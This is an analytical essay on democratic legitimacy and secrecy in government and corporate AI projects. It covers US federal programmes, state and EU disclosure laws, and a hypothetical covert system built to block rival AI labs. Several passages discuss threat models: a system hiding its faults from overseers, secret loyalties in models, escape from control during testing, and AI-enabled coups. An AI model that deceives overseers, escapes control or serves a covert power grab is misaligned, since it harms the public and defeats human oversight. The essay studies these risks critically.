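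Congress knows more about Genesis than Congressman Engel learned about the atomic bomb. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told FedScoop (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*) that he had given the relevant committees details and demonstrations. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November 2026 recommended about $468 million for Genesis. The Defense Department planned to contribute more than $1.3 billion in the same fiscal year, but that total doesn't show how much would go to classified projects.

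The executive order also requires an annual report to the president on the programme's capabilities and results, but it does not require anyone to publish the report.

### A public memorandum with a classified annex

In October 2024, the White House (2024) under President Joe Biden published National Security Memorandum 25, on the government's use of AI for national security. A classified annex covered other sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The White House also published a framework of rules. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned some uses, listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. One ban protected human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

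Citizens could read these limits and argue about them without seeing the annex, but they had to trust that nothing in the annex weakened the limits.

Trump ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026, when he rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is also public, and it provided for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, "to address sensitive national security issues". Readers learn from this phrase that secrets exist, but almost nothing about what kind. The White House didn't have to announce when it had issued the annex.

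EPIC mainly objects that the new memorandum has no framework like the old one. The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the surveillance ban adds little because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. It also gave officials 90 days to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems. That policy could restore some of the detail, though the memorandum doesn't require them to publish it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) defended the change by calling the old document outdated and saying it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". These reasons for changing the rules would not justify keeping the new ones secret.

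The new memorandum also lets agencies develop AI themselves when commercial products are inadequate. That permission is public, so people have notice that the government may build its own models for secret purposes, but not of how powerful those models may be or what officials may do with them.

### Secret rules for testing companies' models

Three days before that memorandum, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, the most capable AI models. The order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies were also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for companies. The order rules out compulsory licences for developing or distributing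 models, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The National Security Agency has a leading role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret work on safety measures and criticism from legislators, who called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

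Hiding the test questions is easy to justify, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass. That reason less clearly justifies hiding the names of the participating companies, or the rules on what happens after a model crosses the threshold. The programme is only a shallow secret, but outsiders can't judge whether it is strict or lax. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" instead of evidence they can verify.

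The government's other testing body has been somewhat more open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI when it signed agreements with them in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The public therefore knows that officials have examined unreleased models, but the announcement didn't identify the models or give the results.

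Trump posted the text of the White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The accord is voluntary, and an auditor's findings help the public only if somebody publishes them.

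On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, religious organizations and companies, among others. "Super Intelligence" in the name means artificial intelligence in general, because a September order had told federal agencies to use the new term instead, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* explains. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group is not a research laboratory. It has until 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

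None of this is evidence that the American government is running a covert AI effort, meaning a project to build or use very powerful AI while hiding the project's existence, aim or intended use from the public. Nor can this record rule one out, because a deep secret would not appear in it.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Every AI company has models that the public can't use, if only because it needs time to test a model before selling it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, and most people knew nothing about it during those seven months. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release anything so capable for months. People knew about this model but couldn't test it or find out what else it could do.

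Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. His estimate appears in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which predicts what companies will do but doesn't claim that any of them has secretly built AGI.

An AI company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, whereas a car company gains little from a new car before it goes on sale. A gap of a few months between building a product and releasing it, ordinary in most industries, therefore matters more in AI. If the unreleased model speeds up research, the company could be two or three generations ahead of anything outsiders have seen by the time it makes an announcement.

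### Reasons for keeping quiet

Theft, misuse and competition are the usual reasons for secrecy, and they justify hiding different things. Somebody who steals a model's weights has the whole model without paying to train it, so nearly everyone outside the open-source movement accepts that companies may guard the weights of their strongest models. Limiting access can also make sense, because a company that lets thousands of outsiders question its newest model makes it easier to copy. The June 2026 memorandum offers companies help against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

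The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold details such as a way around a model's safeguards or a flaw the model has found in widely used software. The company can still announce that the model is good at finding such flaws.

Only the argument from competition gives much reason to hide a model's existence. Rivals who learn that a method has worked can stop spending money on alternatives and may speed up their own efforts. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which had been one of the most valuable facts about it.

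### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to accept this last argument. He thought openness would start a reckless race, and that the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that China's government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

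The Soviet example is a good one, but the Manhattan Project also had to keep its work secret from Germany, and it largely succeeded. German nuclear scientists held by the British in August 1945 at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. American AI companies may also be worse at spying on one another than Stalin's agents were at spying on Los Alamos. If so, publishing what a model can do could tell China little it doesn't already know and still help a competitor in California.

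Kokotajlo worries mainly about what happens inside a secret project. He expects a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the system has the aims its makers intended, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He fears they will miss a fault, and that a system more capable than they are may try to stop them from finding it. He compares this with the physicists' argument about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but expects the argument about AI to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

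If the system turns out to be safe, the same few people will control something that could help them take over the government. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to misuse it, for instance to avoid a trial for risks they took earlier.

He also explains why telling the White House might not help. If a company hides its project from the president, an employee might expose it and the president might shut it down. If the company brings the president in early and talks about the threat from China, he is more likely to see an employee who exposes the project as a traitor. Pozen's argument for overseers depends on them having different interests from the people they oversee, which is no longer true of a president who has joined the project.

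Kokotajlo wants company leaders to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reach an agreed level, they would publish the best scores of the systems they use internally, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and publish a "safety case" explaining why they think the public is not in danger. Employees could criticize the safety case openly without asking permission. The weights would stay secret. He thinks this would put between ten and a thousand times more brainpower into checking the systems. He is less sure of these proposals than of the argument behind them, and he admits that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, a drawback he expects project leaders to exaggerate.

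All this assumes that one company could get far ahead without anyone noticing. A commenter on the forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubts this, because it would require a sudden jump in capability rather than steady acceleration, and because strong competition is more likely. If several companies are always within weeks of one another, none can gain much power from a secret lead, though the public could still be months behind all of them.

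### Other warnings about internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues that companies may apply fewer checks to a model they use themselves than to one they sell. The researchers worry most about AI that does AI research, because it could speed up progress without outsiders knowing. They recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules for who may use a model and for what, and share selected information with governments and the public.

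Somebody who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, that AI able to do the work of those soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. They argue that the danger is greatest if AI systems are loyal to the people in charge instead of to the law, if somebody has built a secret loyalty into a system, or if a small group has sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

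If a company announces what its newest model can do, legislators and rivals will at least know that it has an advantage, and they can ask for access. But the announcement would not reveal a secret loyalty in the model, which even the company's own managers might not know about. To find one, auditors would need to examine how the company trained the model, which they could do without publishing the details.

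### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The framework must cover how the company manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house.

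The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, but internal use doesn't count as release.

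A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This duty to explain redactions is almost exactly what Gutmann and Thompson mean by second-order publicity, but it applies only to documents that the company must publish anyway.

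SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The act doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. Staff without these safety responsibilities have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

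California's act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company working on a secret federal project might therefore have to give California much less information about it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including on published frameworks, redactions and confidential summaries of internal risks. In New York, the summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on New York's general labour law. Congress could temporarily override both states' laws. In June 2026,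 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would do this to certain state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. They must assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and give regulators technical documents on request. Developers who signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They publish a summary only where it is needed to deal with the risks, and may leave out commercial secrets.

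These duties apply only if a company puts the model on the European market, which includes selling a product there that contains the model. According to the act's preamble, a model doesn't count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model used only to help design its successor might therefore be exempt. The act also exempts research before a model reaches the market, and AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

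Unlike California's, European whistleblower rules can protect someone who tells the public directly, for example if she has good reason to believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But they don't override the protection of classified information.

The table separates publicity about a model's content from publicity about secrecy itself.

| What the company discloses | Who receives it | What kind of publicity it is |
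|---|---|---|
| Rules for internal use (California, New York) | The public | About the general policy, not whether a secret model exists |
| Summaries of risks from internal use (California, New York) | A state office | About content, but only for overseers |
| The nature of redactions and reasons for them (California, New York) | The public | About the fact of secrecy |
| A report on a released model (California, New York) | The public | About content, once secrecy about the model has ended |
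| Notice that a model has passed the training threshold (EU) | The European Commission | About a model's existence, at first only for overseers |
| Report on a model's risks (EU code of practice) | The AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | About content, mainly for overseers |

Suppose a large Californian company finishes training a model in February 2027, uses it to write most of its research code and releases it in October. The state office might receive a summary of the risks in the spring. The public could throughout this time read the company's rules for internal use, but the company would not have to mention the model publicly until October. If it never released the model, it would never have to tell the public about it.

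A government that trained such a model for its own armed forces would have to disclose even less to the public, since none of the three laws would apply to it.

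## Whether a covert AI effort could pass the test

These laws don't stop governments from building very powerful AI in secret, so obeying them doesn't show that a government had the right to keep the project secret. Gutmann and Thompson's five conditions are one way to judge whether it did. They wrote the conditions for other kinds of secrets, so any verdict on an AI project is an inference from their work.

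### Four ways to run one project

Imagine researchers building an AI system that can do AI research without human help. Once the system is far enough ahead, the people in charge intend to use it to stop anybody else from building a rival. They could organize the project in four ways:

- In an acknowledged programme, Congress debates and passes a law that states the project's aim, its limits and a date for review. The researchers hide the model's weights, their methods and the place where they work.
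- In a briefed programme, the president tells eight congressional leaders about the project and pays for it from a budget line called "advanced computing".
- In a presidential programme, the president authorizes the project by secret order, and nobody outside the executive branch knows about it.
- In a company project, a firm that already sells AI trains a much stronger model, uses it only in-house and tells no outsiders. It has published a general policy on how it handles unreleased models.

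| Condition | Acknowledged programme | Briefed programme | Presidential programme | Company project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There is a real need for secrecy | Yes, for weights and methods | Yes for weights and methods; doubtful for the aim | The same, but only the executive has judged the need | Yes for weights; doubtful for the aim |
| 2. Only the details are secret | Yes, if the law states the aim | No | No | No |
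| 3. The secrecy is not itself secret | Yes | Only eight legislators know of it | No | No |
| 4. Citizens can decide in advance | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5. Citizens can review the details later | Yes, if the review comes in time | Only if a later government opens the files | Only if a later government opens the files | Only if the company chooses to tell them |
| Result | Can pass | Fails | Fails | Fails |

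In all four versions, the risk of theft is a good reason to hide the weights, but it doesn't justify hiding the project's existence or aim. To justify hiding those, the organizers would have to show that the project would fail if people knew about them. For now, I assume the project could survive a public announcement.

The acknowledged programme can then pass the test, but a vote in Congress doesn't guarantee it. Congress could describe the project so vaguely that its aim stays hidden, or put off the review until every rival is gone.

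The briefed programme is easier to defend than the table suggests. Pozen, borrowing from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, argues that every group of officials represents the public incompletely, so legislators who are let in on a secret add a different kind of representation. But the other 527 members of Congress would be no better off than Senator Ron Wyden was over the warrantless wiretapping. He sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, yet most of its members learned of the operation from the news. Sagar quotes his complaint: "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Voters who don't know that the programme exists can't ask the eight leaders to account for it.

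The presidential programme lacks even those eight. Showing it to a few Justice Department lawyers would help a little, because they would apply laws that elected officials made in public. But an employee who objected might have little protection. According to Mokrosinska, the US Whistleblower Protection Act lets the president exclude any position from its protection if he finds this "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration".

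The president might answer that his officials are still only discussing the idea. Pozen distinguishes deep secrets about what officials have done from deep secrets about the meetings and memos that come before a decision. He expects hidden meetings to produce worse decisions, partly because outsiders with something useful to say don't know that anybody is deciding. The president could keep his officials' conversations private and still announce that they are studying whether to build such a system.

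Pozen also thinks a state secret becomes deeper when its keepers actively mislead observers. A company's secret likewise seems to become deeper when it advertises last year's model as its best while using a far stronger one to write its code.

### How far public notice must reach

An announcement could describe the project in any of these ways, from the vaguest to the most exact:

1. classified AI research;
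2. classified work on AI that can do AI research;
3. a project to put the country permanently ahead in AI;
4. a system meant to stop others from building rivals;
5. the laboratories it would act against, the method and the date.

Americans already know that their government does classified AI research, because officials have said the Genesis Mission includes it. A citizen who knows only this can ask little beyond what it costs. If she hears that the AI will do AI research, she can ask how anyone will keep control of it. If she hears that the plan is to put the country "permanently ahead," she can ask whether it should want such a lead, but she might take the phrase to mean working faster than other countries, as a government might try to lead the world in shipbuilding. Unless the notice mentions stopping rivals, she won't learn that her government intends to act against other people's projects,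 which might belong to allies, universities or her own employer.

Public notice would therefore have to be at least as specific as "a system meant to stop others from building rivals". The three vaguer descriptions aren't sufficient, because a citizen who read them couldn't tell what officials might do, or to whom. The laboratories' names, the method and the date can usually stay secret. But if the method might also shut down hospitals that use the same data centres, citizens need to know that hospitals are at risk.

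The most consistent reading of Mokrosinska is that "classified AI research" would not be adequate notice of a system for stopping rivals. Her example of an acceptable shallow secret, a military research programme whose contents citizens don't know, may suggest that less notice is enough. But that description would also fit the Manhattan Project, which she treats as a deep secret. This reading is an inference, since she doesn't say how specific the public's knowledge must be.

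Vague notice would also leave people unable to understand what was happening to them. Suppose the system secretly spoiled the training runs of a laboratory in Toronto. Its researchers would blame their code, its investors would blame the researchers, and some would give up on the field. Pozen makes this complaint about deep secrets in general, writing that people "will see only chance and circumstance" where officials have acted for a reason.

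The aim may also change after the announcement. A team that Congress funded to automate research could decide two years later that its system should block rivals, and secret programmes tend to expand. "National security" is a weak limit because governments have stretched the phrase. Mokrosinska cites Britain's Security Service Act of 1989, which charged the service with safeguarding the nation's "economic well-being". Officials could use similar wording to justify disabling a foreign company simply for selling a better product. Such a change of aim would need a new notice and a new decision.

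### Ten years is probably too long

If an American official classified the project in October 2026, the default ten-year term would keep it secret until October 2036. The timing condition requires disclosure while people still have enough time to undo the policy. Nobody knows when it would become too late to undo an AI project, but forecasts of automated AI research suggest when that danger might begin.

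In September 2026, OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought there was roughly a 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date was 2050, assuming the milestone is reached before 2100.

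Congress ended the telephone records programme two years after Snowden's first disclosures, so two years is one estimate of how long citizens need to act. Suppose the system could permanently block rivals by December 2028. Citizens would need to learn of it by December 2026, only two months after the official classified it, and the default ten-year term would end almost ten years too late. If nothing irreversible could happen before 2050, the default term would end more than a decade before citizens needed to know, but a twenty-five-year term would still end too late.

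All of these dates are uncertain. OpenAI's is a target, Clark's is one person's estimate, and AI could automate AI research long before it outperforms people at every other kind of office work. There might also be plenty of time to change course after AI research is automated. But the official has to choose a term without knowing which forecast is right, and choosing too long a term could do permanent harm.

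Congress could avoid relying on forecasts by tying disclosure to the use of the system. The law for the acknowledged programme could forbid the researchers to use the system against anyone until two years after they had published its aim and their test results. They would have to wait even if the work went faster than expected, and the details could stay secret for longer if it went slowly. The researchers might fall behind a foreign rival while they waited, so Congress would probably want a way to shorten the delay by a public vote.

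### Can a company's policy count as public agreement?

The company might say that it did give notice. It published a policy explaining that it sometimes uses models in-house before releasing them, legislators and journalists could read the policy, and nobody objected.

This gives notice of a general practice, but it would still be too vague to cover a project to block rivals. Citizens also haven't agreed to the policy. They can't vote it down or replace the managers who wrote it, and the managers can rewrite it next month. People don't give permission for a policy just by reading a notice of it and not objecting.

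The company would do better to argue that it doesn't need permission. Firms routinely keep recipes and designs secret, and nobody expects a vote first. Pozen rejects this kind of argument when officials make it, because a government acts on the public's behalf and can't claim to own its information as a private citizen would. A company can make the claim more honestly because it does own its model, and it may hide the design from competitors. But owning the model doesn't entitle it to decide whether anyone else may ever build one.

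The company would need authority to decide that for everyone, and ownership doesn't give it that authority. Mokrosinska argues that a secret has authority because a political actor with legitimate powers decided to keep it. A board of directors is not such an actor, but she writes only about states, so applying her argument to companies is an inference.

Scheppele's work on secrets between private parties suggests a different complaint. As Pozen explains, a person with a plausible claim to the information has a stronger case that the secret amounts to fraud if she does not know it exists. A customer who relied on the company's policy as a full account of its models might have such a claim, and so might a laboratory that the hidden model was about to disable. Most people the project would affect have no dealings with the company and would find it much harder to show that it owed them anything.

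Public agreement would have to come from a legislature. Congress could let companies run such projects under a published policy, with inspectors and a ban on using the models against other laboratories. The law would count as public agreement, and the policy would show how the company was using that permission. California's rules on internal use are a little like this, but legislators only voted to make companies describe how they manage internal risks, not to approve a project to block everyone else.

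### The case that the stakes defeat the test

So far the acknowledged programme looks able to pass. Someone could still argue that no project with such large consequences should pass, however carefully Congress writes the law:

1. The more a project may do to people, the more they must know before they can agree to it.
2. A project that could change everybody's life leaves few facts that officials can fairly call details.
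3. If it succeeds, nobody can undo it, so a later review corrects nothing.
4. Most of the people it affects live in other countries and have no vote on it.
5. Therefore a democracy can't legitimately authorize such a project while keeping important parts of it secret.

The second step is partly right, because high stakes do reduce what officials may hide. If the researchers thought there was a one-in-twenty chance of losing control of the system, the public notice should include that estimate even if a rival could learn something from it. But voters don't need the system's weights or the data centre's address to judge the project, so officials may still keep those secret.

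Secrecy also does more harm when people disagree about whether there is an emergency. Mokrosinska reports that the philosopher Eric Boot makes this point about the NSA's surveillance. The programme rested on assumptions about the level of danger and the value of privacy, and reasonable citizens disputed both. An AI project would rest on assumptions that people dispute at least as much, including how soon such systems will arrive and whether a rival's system would be more dangerous than one's own. Officials who kept the project secret would settle those disputes for everyone.

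The third step is a serious objection to a review that comes after the system has acted. It is weaker if the law requires a public review before anyone may use the system against a rival, since citizens could still stop the project then. Even that review would come too late if the system escaped human control during testing, so the law would also need to require a review before dangerous tests.

People without a vote are a harder problem. The Blog of the APA describes a democratic idea that citizens should remain co-authors of the policies they are subject to. If an American AI system ended the work of a researcher in Toronto, she would be subject to American policy without being a co-author of it. Under the all-affected principle, she should have had a say in that policy.

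However, openness wouldn't give her a vote. If the United States ran the same project and published every document, she would only have better warning. So the fourth step is an objection to the project itself, whether or not it is secret, and passing the test wouldn't answer it.

### When disclosure is the danger

Defenders of secrecy can also argue that announcing the effort could help cause a catastrophe. A rival state that heard about a system for blocking rivals might cut its own safety tests to finish first, try to steal the model, or bomb the data centre.

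This is a real possibility, and it becomes more likely as the project becomes more threatening. A government could probably announce that it was using AI to design better batteries without frightening anyone. But the projects citizens most need to know about are also the ones whose announcement is most likely to provoke a foreign government.

Officials would still estimate the danger themselves, using evidence they also kept secret. Mark Fenster, who studies government secrecy, treated the huge leaks by WikiLeaks and Snowden as a test of such estimates. According to Mokrosinska, he found that what followed didn't support the government's claims about the need for secrecy. Those leaks concerned diplomacy and surveillance, so they provide little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react to news of an AI meant to disable its own AI.

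The government might not be able to keep the secret, so it would also have to compare announcing the project with having it discovered. Pozen expects citizens to react more angrily to a deep secret when it comes out without warning. A foreign government would probably react the same way, and it would have more reason to assume the worst about a project it had uncovered than about one announced with published limits. The announcement could even include an offer to stop if other countries did.

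Defenders can also point out that democracies authorize terrible things in general terms. Congress declares war without seeing the battle plans. Voters know that their country has nuclear weapons and might use them, but not which cities it targets.

These precedents support the acknowledged programme much better than the hidden ones. A nuclear threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that relies on deterrence has to make public the most frightening part of its policy. War is a less comfortable precedent because a general authorization may cover much less than officials later claim. Pozen observes that Americans in the Second World War "might have felt differently about the decision to declare war" if they had known what weapons could follow from it. A country can also make peace or dismantle its warheads, but perhaps nobody could stop an AI system that had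 shut down every rival.

### A mandate given in advance

A legislature could decide before any crisis what a secret AI project may do. Suppose Congress passed a law in 2027 with these terms:

- The government may build AI that can do AI research, but must return to Congress before the system passes a stated level of capability.
- It may use the system against another AI project only if that project is about to cause deaths on a large scale, and only if a court and a committee with members from both parties agree.
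- It may never use the system to protect a commercial lead or against opponents at home.
- It must publish an account within thirty days of using the system in this way.
- The permission ends after two years unless Congress renews it.

Everybody would then know what the government might do, though not when, how or to whom. A foreign laboratory would know that it risked losing its work if it built something that could kill many people. The law might work partly through that threat, as nuclear weapons do.

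The usual objection, that nobody can write rules for emergencies, seems overstated. Harel and Sharon, whose argument Mokrosinska adopts, hold that no rule can specify exceptional circumstances, because circumstances that fit a rule wouldn't be exceptional. They add that officials would need a further rule to tell them when the normal rules had stopped applying, then another to check that one, and so on. But a town can plan for a flood that it expects once in a century, and the plan is useful even though somebody still has to check the river to know when to use it.

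Real emergency laws have often been loose, which is better evidence against the mandate. The political theorist William Scheuerman found that constitutional emergency clauses focus less on defining an emergency than on procedures for granting and overseeing special powers, which leaves the executive to decide when an emergency exists. Ordinary legislation gives legislators more control because they can extend or withdraw a power as events develop, but they tend to word it broadly in a crisis. In German parliamentary debates on intelligence, members accepted secrecy as legitimate if it was necessary and the law regulated it. Mokrosinska replies that a law regulates little if it lets the executive do whatever it thinks necessary.

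The AI mandate would therefore depend mainly on its prohibitions and dates. "Large-scale deaths" leaves some room for argument, "never to protect a commercial lead" leaves less, and "thirty days" leaves almost none. Congress's duty to publish its journal is a small example of how much a date can matter. The Articles of Confederation required publication every month, except for parts that needed secrecy. The Constitution replaced "monthly" with "from time to time", which Pozen points out allows gaps in publication. Some founders complained about the change at the time.

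Voters might also be agreeing to something they couldn't imagine. Pozen suggests that there may be no rational way to consent to future actions of which one lacks "the faintest understanding". He is writing about completely deep secrets, but the worry also applies to a system more capable than anyone has seen. A voter in 2027 can understand what it means to disable a laboratory's computers, but she can't foresee every method such a system might find or what else it might do along the way. The requirement to return to Congress at a stated level of capability would therefore do more to make her consent meaningful than any description of the technology.

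With limits like these, a covert AI effort could still pass the test, though the stakes make that much harder. But the mandate would still be only an American decision, so the researcher in Toronto would be warned but could not vote on it.

### A plan that works only if nobody expects it

The mandate fails if even a general warning would ruin the plan. Suppose the system can disable every other advanced AI project in the world, but only if it reaches them all on the same night. Laboratories that suspected this would keep copies of their models offline and start again a week later. Suppose also that officials sincerely believe one of those laboratories will otherwise cause a catastrophe. They can't tell the public about the plan, and they can't pass a law allowing such an operation, because the law itself would warn the laboratories.

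Thompson conceded that second-order publicity doesn't work for this kind of policy, so the plan presumably fails his test. He remarked that such policies "may well be ones to which citizens would consent if they had the opportunity", but he and Gutmann had rejected that kind of imagined consent.

Sagar would probably give a mixed verdict. He considers secret decisions legitimate "in the minimal democratic sense", because the people elected the officials and approved the offices they hold. That would cover a president who ordered the plan, though not a company that carried it out. But Sagar thinks the question that matters is whether citizens have any reason to trust officials with the power, and this kind of legitimacy doesn't answer it. Here they would have no reason, since they couldn't examine the evidence about the catastrophe.

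The remaining check would be a leak, but his conditions for a justified leak don't settle what an employee should do. If the officials are right about the danger, exposing the plan could lead to millions of deaths, which would be a disproportionate threat to public safety. If they are wrong, her silence would let a few people take permanent control of the technology. She would have to choose based on evidence that her own superiors had selected. This application to AI is also an inference.

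Mokrosinska's view is the easiest to infer, because she denies that a similar secret, the Manhattan Project, had democratic authority. The AI plan would lack it for the same reason, though the officials could still be vindicated if their political community had no reason to regret what they did.

That judgement seems hard to apply here. Americans might be grateful while the people whose laboratories had been shut down were not, and Mokrosinska doesn't say whether the community includes foreigners. The plan would also leave the planners with the only advanced AI. If they used it to influence what people read and believed about that night, later approval would be poor evidence that they had acted well.

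The plan fails most clearly on the strict view. As Pozen describes that view, deep secrets attract officials because publicity would defeat their purpose, and for a Kantian this is what makes them wrong. Kant's example of a large state with designs on a small neighbour is uncomfortably close to this plan. The verdict on the AI version is still an inference, and the officials could contest it by stating their principle more broadly. They could say that a state may disable a machine that is about to kill millions, which would survive publicity in most places. But their proposal is more accurately described by the principle that a state ahead in AI may disable everyone else's AI without telling its own citizens, and that principle would not survive publicity.
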